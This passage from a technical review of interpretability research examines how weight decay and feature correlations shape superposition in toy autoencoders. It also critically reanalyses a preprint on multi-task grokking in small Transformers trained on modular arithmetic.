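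Finally, features switch on and off independently in all of these experiments, whereas in language, words like "Eiffel" and "Paris" appear together far more often than by chance. Any overlap between the vectors of independent features causes error, but if features tend to occur together, part of the overlap can carry correct information. A network may then be able to make its weights smaller by giving related features a common direction.

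## Networks trained on correlated features

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the toy autoencoder on real text, where some words often occur together. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage, with a 1 for each word present and a 0 for each word absent. In one trained network, "Christmas" on its own gave a reading of only about 0.2 instead of 1. The reading was higher if "December" was also in the passage, because the two words' vectors partly overlapped.

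Interference between "December" and "Christmas" is called constructive because the presence of "December" is evidence for "Christmas". This interference improved the reading in 81% of the held-out passages that contained "Christmas".

When a passage mentions December but not Christmas, a negative bias and the ReLU keep the output for "Christmas" close to zero. The vectors for the twelve months lie roughly in a circle, so when a passage mentions every month, their contributions to that output nearly cancel.

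### Two features that occur together

Elhage and colleagues had already found that how a network stores correlated features depends roughly on how much room it has. If there is enough room, the network gives them perpendicular vectors. With less room, it points their vectors in similar directions, so that they interfere positively. With even less, it stores only their principal component, a single direction for what they have in common. Features that rarely occur together tend to get opposite vectors.

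To see how weight decay affects these choices, suppose that two features are each present in a fraction p of inputs, always at strength 1, and that when one is present, the other is present with probability c. For independent features, c equals p. The table compares three ways to use a single dimension.

| Arrangement | Error | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Store one feature, drop the other | p(1 − p) | λ |
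| Opposite vectors of length 1 | 2pc | 2λ |
| Same direction, each of length 0.71 | p(1 − c) | λ |

When the two vectors point in the same direction, each output is the average of the two features. It is correct when both features are present or both are absent, and wrong by ½ when only one is present. This arrangement has the same penalty as storing a single feature, and its error is lower whenever the features are positively correlated (c > p).

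Without weight decay, the same-direction pair has a lower loss than the opposite pair when c is above 1/3. Weight decay lowers this threshold to (1 − λ/p)/3, which is 0.2 for p = 0.05 and λ = 0.02. The same-direction pair therefore has the lower loss even for some features that are less strongly correlated.

Weight decay can also make correlated features overlap even when each could have its own dimension. For a network without a ReLU, the best vectors can be found by applying the earlier one-feature calculation separately to what the two features have in common and to the difference between them. With p = 0.05 and λ = 0.02, the vectors are perpendicular if the features are independent. They are about 80 degrees apart at c = 0.5 and 63 degrees apart at c = 0.7, and they point in the same direction at c = 0.8 and above. When the correlation is strong enough, the difference between the features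 varies so little that storing it would increase the weight penalty more than it would reduce the error.

### Linear and non-linear superposition

Prieto and colleagues use R² to measure how well a decoder recovers a feature. R² is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the feature's variance, so perfect recovery gives 1 and always guessing the feature's average gives 0. They count overlapping features as in superposition only if some decoder recovers each one with an R² of at least 1 − ε, where ε is a chosen tolerance.

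Such a feature is in linear superposition if a linear decoder, with no ReLU, can reach this R², and in non-linear superposition if only a non-linear decoder can.

Two rare, independent features stored in opposite directions are in non-linear superposition. Shi and colleagues calculate that if each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the ReLU decoder has an R² of 1 − p/(1 − p), or 0.95 at p = 0.05. The best linear decoder reaches only 0.5, however rare the features are. By contrast, if two features share a direction and each is present in 90% of the cases where the other is, a linear decoder reaches 0.95 at the same p.

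The trained network stored the months from the text data in linear superposition. No two of their vectors were perpendicular, yet a linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98.

### Why weight decay favours shared directions

Prieto and colleagues explain the effect of weight decay by comparing the size of the weights in two kinds of solution. If a network uses its ReLU to filter out interference, each stored feature needs a vector of length about 1 for the network to reconstruct it at full magnitude. With n features, ‖W‖² is therefore about n.

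The other solution projects the data onto their m main directions, as principal component analysis does, and discards the rest. The matrix WᵀW is then a projection with m eigenvalues equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. Their sum is ‖W‖², so ‖W‖² equals m.

For 10,000 words and a width of 1,000, filtering requires a squared norm of about 10,000, while projection requires 1,000. Under projection, the average squared length of a word's vector is 0.1, so on average a word's own vector supplies only a tenth of the strength of its reading. If the data lay exactly in 1,000 directions, interference from other words would supply the other nine tenths without error. Real text only comes close to this, so some error remains. Projection has a lower total loss than filtering if it increases the error by less than 9,000λ.

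A network could also reach a squared norm of 1,000 by storing 1,000 words in perpendicular directions and dropping the other 9,000. This too is a projection onto 1,000 directions, but projecting onto the main directions of the data gives the lowest error. If features are independent, the main directions are the individual features that vary most. When features are rare, these are the most frequent ones, so the projection stores the m most frequent features and drops the rest, much as the networks of Liu and colleagues did under positive weight decay. If features are correlated, each main direction combines many of them, so a feature can keep a short vector instead of disappearing.

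Weight decay can reduce overlap between independent features and increase it between correlated ones. In the linear calculation, each stored direction incurs a penalty, so storing a direction lowers the total loss only if the data's variance along it exceeds λ/2. Correlated features can reach this threshold together by sharing a direction, while an independent feature must reach it alone.

### Twelve features in a circle

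Prieto and colleagues first tested this idea on twelve artificial features representing the months. To generate an input, they picked a month, blurred it slightly, and made each feature more likely to be active the closer its month was to the chosen one. With their default settings and no blur, the chosen month's feature is active 95% of the time, the features for the two adjacent months are each active 91% of the time, and the feature for the month six months away is active 0.1% of the time.

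A network without a ReLU learned the main directions of these data at each width. At narrow widths, these directions placed the twelve vectors in a circle in calendar order. The ReLU network learned the same circle at narrow widths, so it was using linear superposition even though it could have filtered interference. From width 6 to width 10, it stored the features as opposite pairs, and at width 12 it gave each feature its own dimension.

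Twelve features fit into opposite pairs only if the width is at least six. These pairs cause little error because opposite months are almost never active together. But six pairs of unit vectors have a squared norm of 12, while projection onto six directions has a squared norm of 6, so a large enough weight decay penalty should make the network keep the projection at greater widths.

The switch to non-linear superposition also occurs when the data is not circular. When Prieto and colleagues used features correlated along a figure of eight or over the surface of a sphere, the linear and ReLU networks again had similar overlaps at widths 2 and 3, but the overlaps diverged at larger widths.

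### Ten thousand words

The text came from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Prieto and colleagues removed very common words such as prepositions and kept the 10,000 most frequent of the rest. Each input covered 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and recorded only which of these words appeared, not how often or in what order. They had about 1.6 million inputs for training and 180,000 for validation.

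UMAP draws a two-dimensional map in which points that were close in many dimensions tend to stay close. In UMAP maps of the words, those of the same kind, such as verbs, proper names and sports terms, formed clusters at a width of 200 without weight decay. The clusters weakened as the width rose to 800, but reappeared at that width with weight decay. In a comparison across several widths, clusters were visible over a larger range of widths with λ = 4 than with λ = 0.

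This is modest evidence for the norm argument. Prieto and colleagues compared only two strengths of decay and judged the clusters by eye. They coloured the maps by word categories that a language model proposed and they corrected by hand. Two other mapping methods also showed clusters, so UMAP probably did not create them. But the UMAP maps are based only on the vectors' directions, not their lengths, so they can't show whether ‖W‖² fell from about n towards m.

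A weight decay of 4 is also strong. The learning rate started at 0.001 and fell to around zero over about 32,000 steps. If the optimiser was AdamW, which Prieto and colleagues used for some other experiments, the total decay would be similar to that in Liu and colleagues' runs with weight decay set to about 0.6. Near that setting, Liu and colleagues' networks, which were trained on independent features, stored roughly one feature per dimension. The norm argument assumes a penalty in the loss, so it is only a guide under AdamW.

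Prieto and colleagues also varied the length of the text in each input. Longer passages contain more active words, which by itself increases interference, but they also strengthen the patterns of co-occurrence. As passages got longer, fewer main directions accounted for 95% of the variance in the data, and a linear decoder could reproduce more of the ReLU network's output. Stronger correlations thus changed how the network stored its features, even without a change in weight decay.

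Different groups of words lost their shared structure at different widths. The months formed a circle in narrow networks, but their vectors became nearly perpendicular as the width grew. The first ten Roman numerals, which are rarer than the months, kept an ordered arrangement at widths where the months had already lost their circle.

With an R² threshold of 0.5, a network of width 800 had the 522 most frequent words in linear superposition and 4,073 others in non-linear superposition. It makes sense that a linear decoder does best on frequent words, because they account for much of the variance and strongly influence the main directions.

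The clusters and circles also appeared with data from OpenWebText, a broader collection of web pages, and in a small Transformer trained with AdamW (λ = 0.05) to list every word it had seen so far. The arrangements are therefore not peculiar to one dataset or to autoencoders, but neither experiment repeated the comparison between different strengths of weight decay.

### What the clusters cost

A network that relies on context does worse when the context is unusual. The word "mbar" (millibar) is an extreme example. In every validation passage that contained it, interference from words such as "barometric" and "inHg" (inches of mercury) helped the network reconstruct it, and without these words the network could not reconstruct it at all. "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members had R² values above 0.5 in real passages but close to zero when each was the only word in the input.

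A network too narrow to reconstruct a word accurately can still place it near words with related meanings. Prieto and colleagues separately mapped the words with an R² below 0.3, and these words still clustered by meaning. At a width of 200, the science words split into medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology, although the network reconstructed many of them only partially.

Prieto and colleagues did not report how weight decay changed the reconstruction of individual words, so it is unknown which words are reconstructed less accurately when clusters form. Weight decay penalizes each direction the network stores, which suggests that rare words correlated with few others would lose the most accuracy. Suppose that ten words each appear in one passage in 1,000. If they are independent, each has a variance of about 0.001, and in the linear calculation the network drops each word once λ exceeds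 0.002. If the ten always appear together, the variance along their common direction is ten times as large, and the network keeps that direction until λ reaches 0.02. A direct test would measure each word's R² with and without decay, then compare the changes for words of similar frequency with and without strong correlations.

Overlap between two feature vectors has no effect if the features never occur together. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, therefore multiply the dot product of the two vectors by the average product of the features' strengths. They call the result effective interference, which is constructive if positive and destructive if negative. They applied the measure to sparse autoencoders, which split a network's hidden states into many candidate features. In the most constrained designs, features that were active together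 overlapped less. Designs with a bias, or with separate vectors for reading and writing, retained more constructive interference.

Costa and Tolooshams caution that a positive sign shows only that two contributions reinforce each other. The overlap may still not reduce the error, because the contributions can reinforce each other too much. Prieto and colleagues test more directly whether the overlap helps by comparing a word's reading with and without its context.

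Merging correlated properties can be a problem for researchers who want to find individual features. Shi and colleagues point out that merging may count as a failure under a method designed to find a separate direction for each property, even if it lets the network reconstruct its inputs with smaller weights.

### Circles with other causes

Principal component analysis of text data arranges the months in a circle without any trained network, so weight decay is not necessary for the circle. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trace the circle to a symmetry in language. How often two months appear together depends only on the time between them, so January and February appear together as often as June and July. Karkada and colleagues prove that this symmetry produces the circle in word-embedding models,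 which represent each word as a vector learned from the words around it.

The circle of months persisted after every sentence containing two months was removed, provided the embeddings had a moderate number of dimensions. The proposed explanation is that a hidden variable controls co-occurrence among words more generally. For months, this could be the time of year, which also affects how often each month appears near words such as "snow" or "harvest". December and January can therefore get similar vectors without appearing in the same sentence. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the mathematics to other symmetries and derives the circle of fifths, a standard arrangement of musical keys, in learned representations of chords.

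Some circles do not come from correlations. Networks trained on modular addition often arrange the numbers in a circle, although every pair of numbers appears exactly once in the full set of examples. Prieto and colleagues explain this by distinguishing presence-coding features, such as whether a passage contains "cat", from value-coding features, such as an angle or a map coordinate. To do modular addition, the network needs the sine and cosine of certain angles, and plotting the numbers by these two values produces a circle even if no features overlap.

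One network received pairs of large US cities and had to give the compass direction from one to the other. No pair of cities was more common than any other, but the network's representations contained a map. A linear decoder trained on some of the cities predicted the coordinates of the others with an average R² of 0.98. With only the directions that encoded coordinates, the network's accuracy fell from 98% to 93%. Without them, it fell to 22%. In a network trained on addition modulo 113 with a weight decay of 4, accuracy was 94% with only the sine and cosine directions and 3% without them.

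## Transformers trained on several arithmetic tasks

A network that must multiply as well as add needs features beyond the sines and cosines for addition, and one set of weights must produce them all. Xu's preprint on multi-task grokking is the most detailed attempt to find out how several algorithms fit into the same weights.

### Three operations, one trunk

The networks described earlier learn x + y and x · y modulo 97. Xu also trained networks with a third head for x² + y². Both kinds have a two-layer trunk with a width of 128. The two-task networks have about 303,000 weights, and the three-task networks have about 315,000.

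Half of the 9,409 possible input pairs served as training data and the rest as test data. Training used AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001, batches of 512 pairs, six strengths of weight decay from 0 to 1, and three random seeds per setting. Every network with some weight decay eventually learned all its tasks, and none of the networks without it did.

Learning several operations together took longer than learning one. At λ = 1, networks trained on a single operation reached 90% test accuracy after 2,000 to 3,700 steps, while the three-task networks took between 12,300 and 30,500, depending on the seed and the operation. In all three seeds, the networks learned multiplication first, then the sum of squares, then addition, though the order was less regular at weaker decay. Xu suggests that the sum of squares follows multiplication because the two have a similar structure. Modulo 97, the sum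 of squares is a product, (x + 22y)(x − 22y), because 22² is equivalent to −1.

### Rebuilding a network from its training path

Xu calculated the reconstruction threshold k* in five steps:

1. Save all the weights every 100 or 200 training steps, and keep at most 100 of these snapshots.
2. Subtract the initial weights from each snapshot. The result is a displacement, a list of about 300,000 numbers that gives how far each weight has moved.
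3. Find the principal directions of the displacements, and rank them by the share of the squared lengths that each accounts for.
4. Return to the initial weights and add only the part of the final displacement that lies along the first k directions.
5. Test the rebuilt network. The threshold k* is the smallest k at which its test accuracy exceeds 90% on every task.

Across 30 networks, k* was between 3 and 10. Xu treats these low values as evidence that the algorithms overlap.

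However, a single direction, the straight line from the initial weights, is always enough to reach the final weights. Xu's method needs more than one because it fits the directions to the whole path the weights take during training, not just its end. A network that learned a hundred tasks would still have k* = 1 if its weights moved in a straight line, while a network that learned one task along a winding path could have a much larger k*. The threshold therefore measures how well the main directions of the path approximate its end point, not how many dimensions the algorithms fill.

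#### How much concentration to expect

Paths through spaces with very many dimensions look low-dimensional even when they are random. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that once a long random walk's average position is subtracted, its first principal direction accounts for about 60% of its variance and the first two for about 80%. Xu did not subtract the average when calculating k*, and without that step the first direction of a random walk accounts for about 81% and the first five for about 96%.

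In Xu's networks with seed 42, the first direction accounted for 90–97% and the first five for about 99%. The paths were thus more concentrated than a random walk, but a steady drift would also concentrate them, because the first direction would capture the drift.

Weight decay is one source of drift. At λ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.001, a weight that the loss does not sustain halves about every 690 steps. Almost nothing is left of a network's random initial weights by the time it has learned its tasks, so the removal of those weights makes up a large part of every later displacement. Some of the first direction may therefore be unrelated to arithmetic.

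Xu also looked at the attention weights alone. Their first direction accounted for 55–77% of the variance in networks trained on two tasks and 49–65% in networks trained on three. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (Xu, 2026) reports 68–83% for networks trained on one task. Xu interprets the decline to mean that each extra algorithm needs extra dimensions, but it could also mean that networks trained on more tasks take a longer and less direct path.

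#### Accuracy below the threshold

Xu describes the reconstruction as abrupt, with accuracy near chance below k* and near perfect above it. The detailed results in the preprint's appendix show a more gradual change. The table gives these results for a three-task network at λ = 1, for which k* is 5. Chance accuracy is 1–2%.

| Directions used | Share of squared displacement | Addition | Multiplication | Sum of squares |
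|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.7% | 20.4% | 36.7% | 47.5% |
| 2 | 95.9% | 5.6% | 8.2% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 98.0% | 74.4% | 89.2% | 94.8% |
| 4 | 98.8% | 72.5% | 76.2% | 87.7% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 96.5% | 99.9% | 99.3% |

If the required accuracy were 70% instead of 90%, k* for this network would be 3. In a two-task network at λ = 0.1, accuracy on addition rose steadily from 10% with one direction to 51% with four and 91% with nine.

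Three directions were enough for 74–95% accuracy in the network above. This also contradicts Xu's claim that the first three directions only record the memorising of training examples and contribute nothing to generalisation.

The results for a single direction are harder to interpret, because a network can score above chance without learning an algorithm. All three operations give the same answer when x and y are swapped, and for about half of the test pairs, the swapped pair is in the training data. A network that had only memorised its examples, but ignored the order of the inputs, could therefore reach about 50% test accuracy. One direction gave 48–59% on the sum of squares at every strength of weight decay, which this kind of memorisation might explain.

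#### Does k* rise or fall with more tasks?

Xu is inconsistent about whether networks trained on three tasks need more directions than those trained on two. In one passage, Xu reports that they need fewer, because extra tasks constrain the solution and pack the algorithms more tightly. In a later passage, Xu reports that the number of directions needed (k*) rises from about 5 with two tasks to about 7 with three, because each task adds features of its own.

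k* averaged 6.6 over the 15 networks trained on two tasks and 5.3 over the 15 trained on three, which is some evidence that it falls when a third task is added. But the difference is small compared with the spread between seeds, and at λ = 0.3 the average rose from 5.7 with two tasks to 6.3 with three. Even a reliable fall would not show that the algorithms were packed more tightly, since the shape of the path and the length of training also affect k*.

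### Small changes that destroy the network

Xu also tried to compress trained networks using only their initial and final weights. The first method took the change in each weight matrix during training and kept only its strongest directions. With 64 of the 128 directions, accuracy fell to about 1%, which is chance. With all 128, accuracy was 99.6% on addition and 99.9% on multiplication.

The second method kept the largest 50% of the weight changes and reset the other weights to their initial values. These changes accounted for 99.3% of the squared displacement, yet accuracy again fell to chance. It began to recover only when the method kept 80% of the changes.

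The third test multiplied the whole displacement by 0.95 or 1.05. Either change reduced accuracy to between 0.7% and 1.5%.

Xu infers from these tests that the solution lies along few directions of the path but uses every weight matrix at full rank. These two claims are compatible because a single direction in parameter space can change every matrix at full rank. But the test at 64 directions per matrix does not establish full rank, because a network with 96 might still work.

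The scaling result is hard to reconcile with the reconstructions. Multiplying the displacement by 0.95 moves the network by 5% of the displacement's length, or 0.25% of its squared length. At k*, the reconstructions of two-task networks left out between 0.1% and 0.8% of the squared length, an error of about 3% to 9% of the length, yet they were still more than 90% accurate.

| Change to a two-task network | Squared displacement missing or altered | Accuracy |
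|---|---|---|
| Rebuild from 5 directions (λ = 1, k* = 7) | 0.6% | 68% and 84% |
| Rebuild from 7 directions (same network) | 0.2% | 96% and 98% |
| Reset the smaller half of the changes | 0.7% | chance |
| Multiply the displacement by 0.95 | 0.25% | chance |

The comparison is approximate because the reconstruction figures are averages over the whole path, while the other two are for its end point. But the gap in accuracy is very large. It would also be surprising for the scaled network to fail completely, since its weights are 95% of the final weights plus 5% of the initial ones.

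Both results can be right if some directions matter far more than others. Scaling changes the first direction by 5%, while the reconstructions reproduce that direction exactly and leave out only minor ones. The network might be extremely sensitive to its position along the first direction, which Xu could have tested by scaling that direction alone. The scaling test might also contain a mistake, which others could check for because the code is public.

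### Superposition or separation?

Xu defines parameter-space superposition loosely, to include weight matrices that encode several circuits at full rank, reconstruction from few directions, and algorithms that share a subspace without disrupting each other. Xu concludes in one section that the networks implement their algorithms through overlapping directions instead of separate modules, but writes in the discussion that they accommodate several circuits by "geometric separation rather than superposition".

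The argument for separation is based mainly on the task heads. The cosine between the weights of two heads is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. Its absolute value stayed below 0.08 throughout training in all networks, and with three tasks the cosine was between −0.01 and 0.008. Xu takes this to mean that the tasks occupy subspaces that do not overlap.

Nearly perpendicular heads are weak evidence of this, because the three-task heads are about as perpendicular as heads with random weights would be. Each head has 97 × 128 = 12,416 weights, and two random vectors with that many entries typically have a cosine of about ±0.009.

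Two heads can also be perpendicular and still read the same features. If one head is a copy of the other with its 97 answers shuffled, both use the same directions of the trunk's output. The cosine between them is still close to zero, provided that each head's weights average to about zero across the answers. If two heads each used 97 directions of a 128-dimensional output, they would have to share at least 66 of them. The number that each head actually used is unknown.

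Training gradients suggest some overlap between addition and multiplication. At λ = 1, the gradients of the two tasks' losses had a cosine similarity of 0.24 to 0.38 in the two-task networks, compared with 0.77 to 0.84 for two batches of the same task. This means the gradients of the two tasks pointed partly in the same direction. At λ = 0.5, the similarity between tasks ranged from −0.17 to 0.18, so their gradients were sometimes partly opposed. However, gradients show how the weights are changing, not which weights each finished algorithm uses.

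Another argument for shared circuits comes from the order in which the tasks are learned. Xu tracked the attention weights of a three-task network during training and found that they followed a single path, with the three operations reaching high accuracy at successive points along it. Xu concludes that the tasks do not need separate circuits. But a shared trunk has only one set of weights, so it would follow a single path even if each operation had its own circuit.

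Separation and superposition could also occur in different parts of the same network. All the operations might share the same trunk weights while each head reads a different part of the hidden state. To find out, researchers would need to identify the weights or features that each operation depends on and measure how much they overlap. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) studies a task that suits this approach. Control bits in the input determine which other bits the network must check for parity (whether the number of ones is odd), and some problems combine several of these subtasks. Pruning a network trained on this task can show whether it can lose one skill and keep the others. A similar test on Xu's networks would reveal more about overlap than k* does.

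### Deleting part of the gradient

In another experiment, Xu changed the training itself. The gradient g at each step has a part along the main directions of the path and a part g⊥ perpendicular to them. The modified training used

g_new = g − f × g⊥,

where f is the fraction of the perpendicular part to delete. The table gives the average number of steps that the tasks took to reach 90% test accuracy.

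| Fraction deleted | Two tasks | Three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14,050 | 22,400 |
| 1% | 18,100 | 28,400 |
| 2% | 21,050 | 36,200 |
| 3% | 23,400 | 32,500 |
| 5% | 36,900 | 32,000 |
| 7% | 42,500 | 50,100 |
| 10%, 15% and 25% | failed within 50,000 | failed within 60,000 |
| 50% | 36,850 | not reported |

Xu sees a sharp threshold near 10%. Xu also concludes that two-task networks recover at 50%, supposedly because they have spare routes to a general solution, while three-task networks do not recover at any level. But the preprint's three-task results stop at 25%, so they don't support this contrast.

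The threshold is also uncertain, because a network counted as failing if it did not reach 90% within the time allowed. With 7% deleted, the two-task network took 42,500 of its 50,000 steps, and the slowest operation in the three-task network took 56,000 of 60,000. With 10% deleted, both might have succeeded if trained a little longer.

All the runs in the table used one seed and λ = 1. Even without any deletion, the average time for three tasks ranged from about 13,100 to 24,400 steps across the three seeds in the main experiment. The rise from 1% to 7% with two tasks is too regular to be noise alone, but the recovery at 50% appears in only one run.

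AdamW also changes the effect of the deletion. Removing a fraction f of the perpendicular part is the same as shrinking the whole gradient by a fraction f and then restoring the part along the main directions to its original size. AdamW divides by the typical gradient size, which largely cancels the overall shrinkage and leaves the main directions boosted by a factor of 1/(1 − f) relative to the perpendicular part. This factor is 1.11 at f = 10% and 2 at f = 50%. If the deletion came before AdamW's division, as the formula implies, the experiment tests what happens when training overemphasises the main directions.

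The same reasoning weakens a control experiment. Xu repeated the procedure at f = 25% with random directions in place of the main ones and found no delay, while the main directions caused a delay of 70–140%. A few random directions contain almost none of the gradient, so the random version shrinks nearly the whole gradient by a quarter, and AdamW cancels this. The control would therefore probably have shown no delay even if the perpendicular part was important. A better control would boost different directions that together contained as much of the gradient as the main ones.

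### Independent studies of shared representations

Xu has continued this work. *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) trains networks of up to 2.2 million weights on the same three operations, and *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026) uses a three-task network to look for features that one operation reuses from another. The second paper reports the same learning times for its network as the preprint reports for seed 42, so it extends the original experiment rather than replicating it. No other group appears to have repeated the reconstruction or deletion tests.

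In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) trained a one-layer Transformer on addition, subtraction and multiplication modulo 97, with weight decay fixed at λ = 1. The input included a symbol for the operation, and all operations used the same output layer.

They examined the features directly by splitting the weights into sine and cosine waves of different frequencies. A network trained only on addition relied on a few frequencies, while one trained only on multiplication used all of them, mostly their cosines. A network trained on the mixture showed both patterns in the embedding, the layer that turns each input number into a vector. Addition and subtraction came to use the same pattern at the output, although networks trained on only one of them had developed quite different ones.

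This is better evidence than k* that several algorithms coexist in the same weights, because it identifies traces of each one. It does not demonstrate feature superposition, because the embedding has 128 dimensions and only 97 numbers to represent, so all the sine and cosine waves can fit in perpendicular directions.

Training on 30% of the possible pairs was enough for each operation alone, but the mixture needed more data. In the mixture, multiplication improved more slowly than the other two operations, whereas Xu's networks learned it first. Furuta and colleagues think that the operations' different frequency patterns may conflict.

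Researchers froze parts of a network trained on one operation and trained the rest on another to test what the operations could share. Freezing the embedding learned on addition hindered learning multiplication, and vice versa. But freezing the layers between the embedding and the output helped the network learn either operation faster after training on the other. Addition and multiplication thus seem to need different input features, while part of the later computation can serve both.

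Some combinations of tasks helped. A network trained on 30% of the data could not learn a² + ab + b² alone, but training on a² + b² and (a + b)² as well helped it to generalise. The hard operation is half the sum of the two easier ones, so the network may directly reuse their features for it. Pairing a³ + ab with (a + b)³ also raised accuracy, but it levelled off below 100%.

The blog post *model multitasking can a model learn two different tasks* describes a smaller project that trained a one-layer Transformer on addition and subtraction modulo 79. The network learned both operations with all three seeds. In the network the post analyses, addition relied mainly on one frequency and subtraction mainly on another, which suggests separate pathways. The periodic patterns in single neurons also looked like several waves added together, which the post interprets as possible superposition. These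 are the same two readings that conflict in Xu's preprint, and the post does not test which is right.

The choice of tasks can also determine what a network represents. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) trained Transformers from scratch on seven tasks about a world of cities. Networks trained on a single task arranged the cities in varying ways, while training on several tasks made the arrangements more alike. A representation has less freedom to vary when many tasks must use it. In *The Effects of Multi-Task Learning on ReLU Neural Network Functions*, adding a second task also reduced the number of equally good solutions, but the reason there was the weight penalty.

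*Attention to task structure for cognitive flexibility* (2026) built its tasks by combining sensory and motor cues, so some tasks shared a cue. How well networks learned the tasks depended on the network's design and on how varied and connected the tasks were.

*The Geometry of Multitask Learning* (2026) gives one theoretical reason why the mix of tasks matters. It analyses simpler statistical models in which all tasks depend on the same few directions of the input. The direction that the tasks use least limits how accurately a learner can estimate the whole shared representation, so adding more tasks that rely on the other directions does little to improve it. In Xu's three-task networks, addition has the least in common with the other operations, and at λ = 1 it was the last to generalise. The parallel is only suggestive, because the theory does not cover Transformers. One could test it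 by replacing the sum of squares with a second operation that resembles addition.

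## How weight decay changes multi-task training

Xu's two-task and three-task networks generally learned sooner under stronger weight decay. Over most of the range, halving the decay roughly doubled the training time. This description is simpler than Xu's, which divides the results into distinct phases with a critical weight decay near λ = 0.3.

### Results at six strengths

The first table gives the results for two tasks, averaged over three seeds. A task's grokking step is the first step at which its test accuracy reaches 90%, and k* is the reconstruction threshold.

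| λ | Addition, steps | Multiplication, steps | λ × addition steps | Mean k* | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | never | | | −49.5 |
| 0.1 | 97,967 | 98,833 | 9,797 | 8.3 | −17.4 |
| 0.2 | 45,167 | 45,067 | 9,033 | 7.7 | not tabulated |
| 0.3 | 28,467 | 28,267 | 8,540 | 5.7 | not tabulated |
| 0.5 | 16,267 | 16,200 | 8,133 | 5.0 | −35.7 |
| 1.0 | 13,333 | 13,133 | 13,333 | 6.3 | −63.4 |

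The curvature is the lowest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. A negative value means the loss curves downwards in at least one direction, so the network is near a saddle point rather than at a minimum.

The second table gives the averages for three tasks. These networks also failed to learn at λ = 0.

| λ | Multiplication | Sum of squares | Addition | λ × average steps | Mean k* |
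|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 177,900 | 181,400 | 179,900 | 18,000 | 6.0 |
| 0.2 | 78,500 | 81,800 | 82,200 | 16,200 | 5.3 |
| 0.3 | 53,900 | 54,600 | 54,500 | 16,300 | 6.3 |
| 0.5 | 25,000 | 25,800 | 26,300 | 12,800 | 4.3 |
| 1.0 | 15,300 | 18,400 | 21,100 | 18,300 | 4.3 |

These averages are noisy. Xu later trained a second set of three-task networks at three of the strengths. At λ = 1, the new networks took about 12,100 steps on average, compared with 18,300 in the first set. At λ = 0.1, they took 152,400, compared with 179,700.

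### Is there a critical value?

If training time is inversely proportional to λ, their product should be constant. For two tasks, the product rises only from about 8,100 to 9,800 as λ falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and it does not jump at 0.3.

Xu divides the runs into a fast regime, at λ = 0.5 and above, and a slow one, at 0.3 and below, but there were no runs between those values. If the time were inversely proportional to λ, it would grow by a factor of 1.67 as λ fell from 0.5 to 0.3, and it grew by 1.75. With three tasks it grew by 2.1, which is better evidence of a change in regime, but the excess over 1.67 is about the same size as the difference between Xu's two sets of runs.

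An inverse law can also explain the failure at λ = 0 without a separate phase, because training time grows without limit as λ approaches zero. Even at λ = 0.01, two-task networks would need about a million steps, four times Xu's longest training budget.

The results depart most clearly from the law between λ = 0.5 and λ = 1. The law predicts that this increase would cut the two-task time to about 8,100 steps, but the networks took 13,300.

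The reconstruction threshold, k*, also changes direction there. With two tasks, k* was 5 for every seed at λ = 0.5 and 6 or 7 at λ = 1. Weaker decay requires more directions only for λ up to 0.5, although Xu describes the trend as monotonic. With three tasks, the average k* was highest at λ = 0.3. The longer training under weak decay may also affect k*.

Another of Xu's measurements is evidence against compression. In three-task networks trained without weight decay, the first principal direction accounted for about 70–80% of the variation in the attention weights, compared with 50–55% at λ = 1. The path was therefore more concentrated along one direction without decay, although those networks had learned only their training examples.

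#### Curvature and the order of batches

Xu reports that the curvature deepens under strong decay but levels off around −15 at λ = 0.3 and below. A straight line through the values at λ = 1.0 and λ = 0.5 gives −13.5 at λ = 0.1, where the measured average was −17.4 with a standard deviation of 7.9. The tabulated values therefore fit a steady change as well as they fit a plateau.

Curvature also doesn't determine how long training takes. Three-task networks at λ = 1 reached curvatures between −10 and −19, similar to two-task networks at λ = 0.1, but learned about five times faster. Without weight decay, two-task networks had strongly negative curvature and did not learn.

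Xu's other evidence for phases comes from changing the order of training batches. Xu takes a gradient step on one batch and then on a second, returns to the starting weights, and takes the steps in the opposite order. Xu then computes the "commutator defect", which is the distance between the two end points divided by the product of the step lengths. It is larger where the gradient changes quickly as the weights change.

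In every run that learned its tasks, the defect rose before test accuracy did. With two tasks, the gap between the two rises was 53% of the grokking time at λ = 1, 5% at λ = 0.5 and 70% at λ = 0.1. Xu calls λ = 0.5 the "efficient" regime because of this dip and the low k*. With three tasks, the dip disappeared, and the gaps at the same λ values were 82%, 77% and 97% of the grokking time.

In two-task networks, the defect rose smoothly when λ was 0.5 or higher, but repeatedly spiked and fell back when λ was 0.3 or lower. This is the most direct sign that something changes near 0.3, but Xu's plot of it shows only one seed. The spikes also make it hard to tell when the rise began, because more frequent measurements are more likely to catch an early spike.

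Measurements at the end of training have a similar problem. Xu notes that the λ = 0.5 networks were still in transition at their last checkpoint, while the λ = 0.1 networks had finished. The gradients of addition and multiplication agreed at λ = 1 but not at λ = 0.5. Xu attributes this difference to competition between the tasks, but the unfinished transition at λ = 0.5 could also help explain it.

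Varying the size of the network would better test whether λ has a critical value. If it does, Xu's measurements should change more abruptly near that value as networks grow, just as the transition that Guo and colleagues found by changing the width becomes sharper in larger networks.

### A ratio that is close to 1 by default

Xu describes training as "integrable" at every non-zero strength of decay. Xu bases this on a ratio, ρ, that compares the length of the vector between the two end points in the batch experiment with the length of the part of that vector perpendicular to the main directions of the training path. Xu finds that ρ is about 1.000 and infers that curvature does not push the network off its path.

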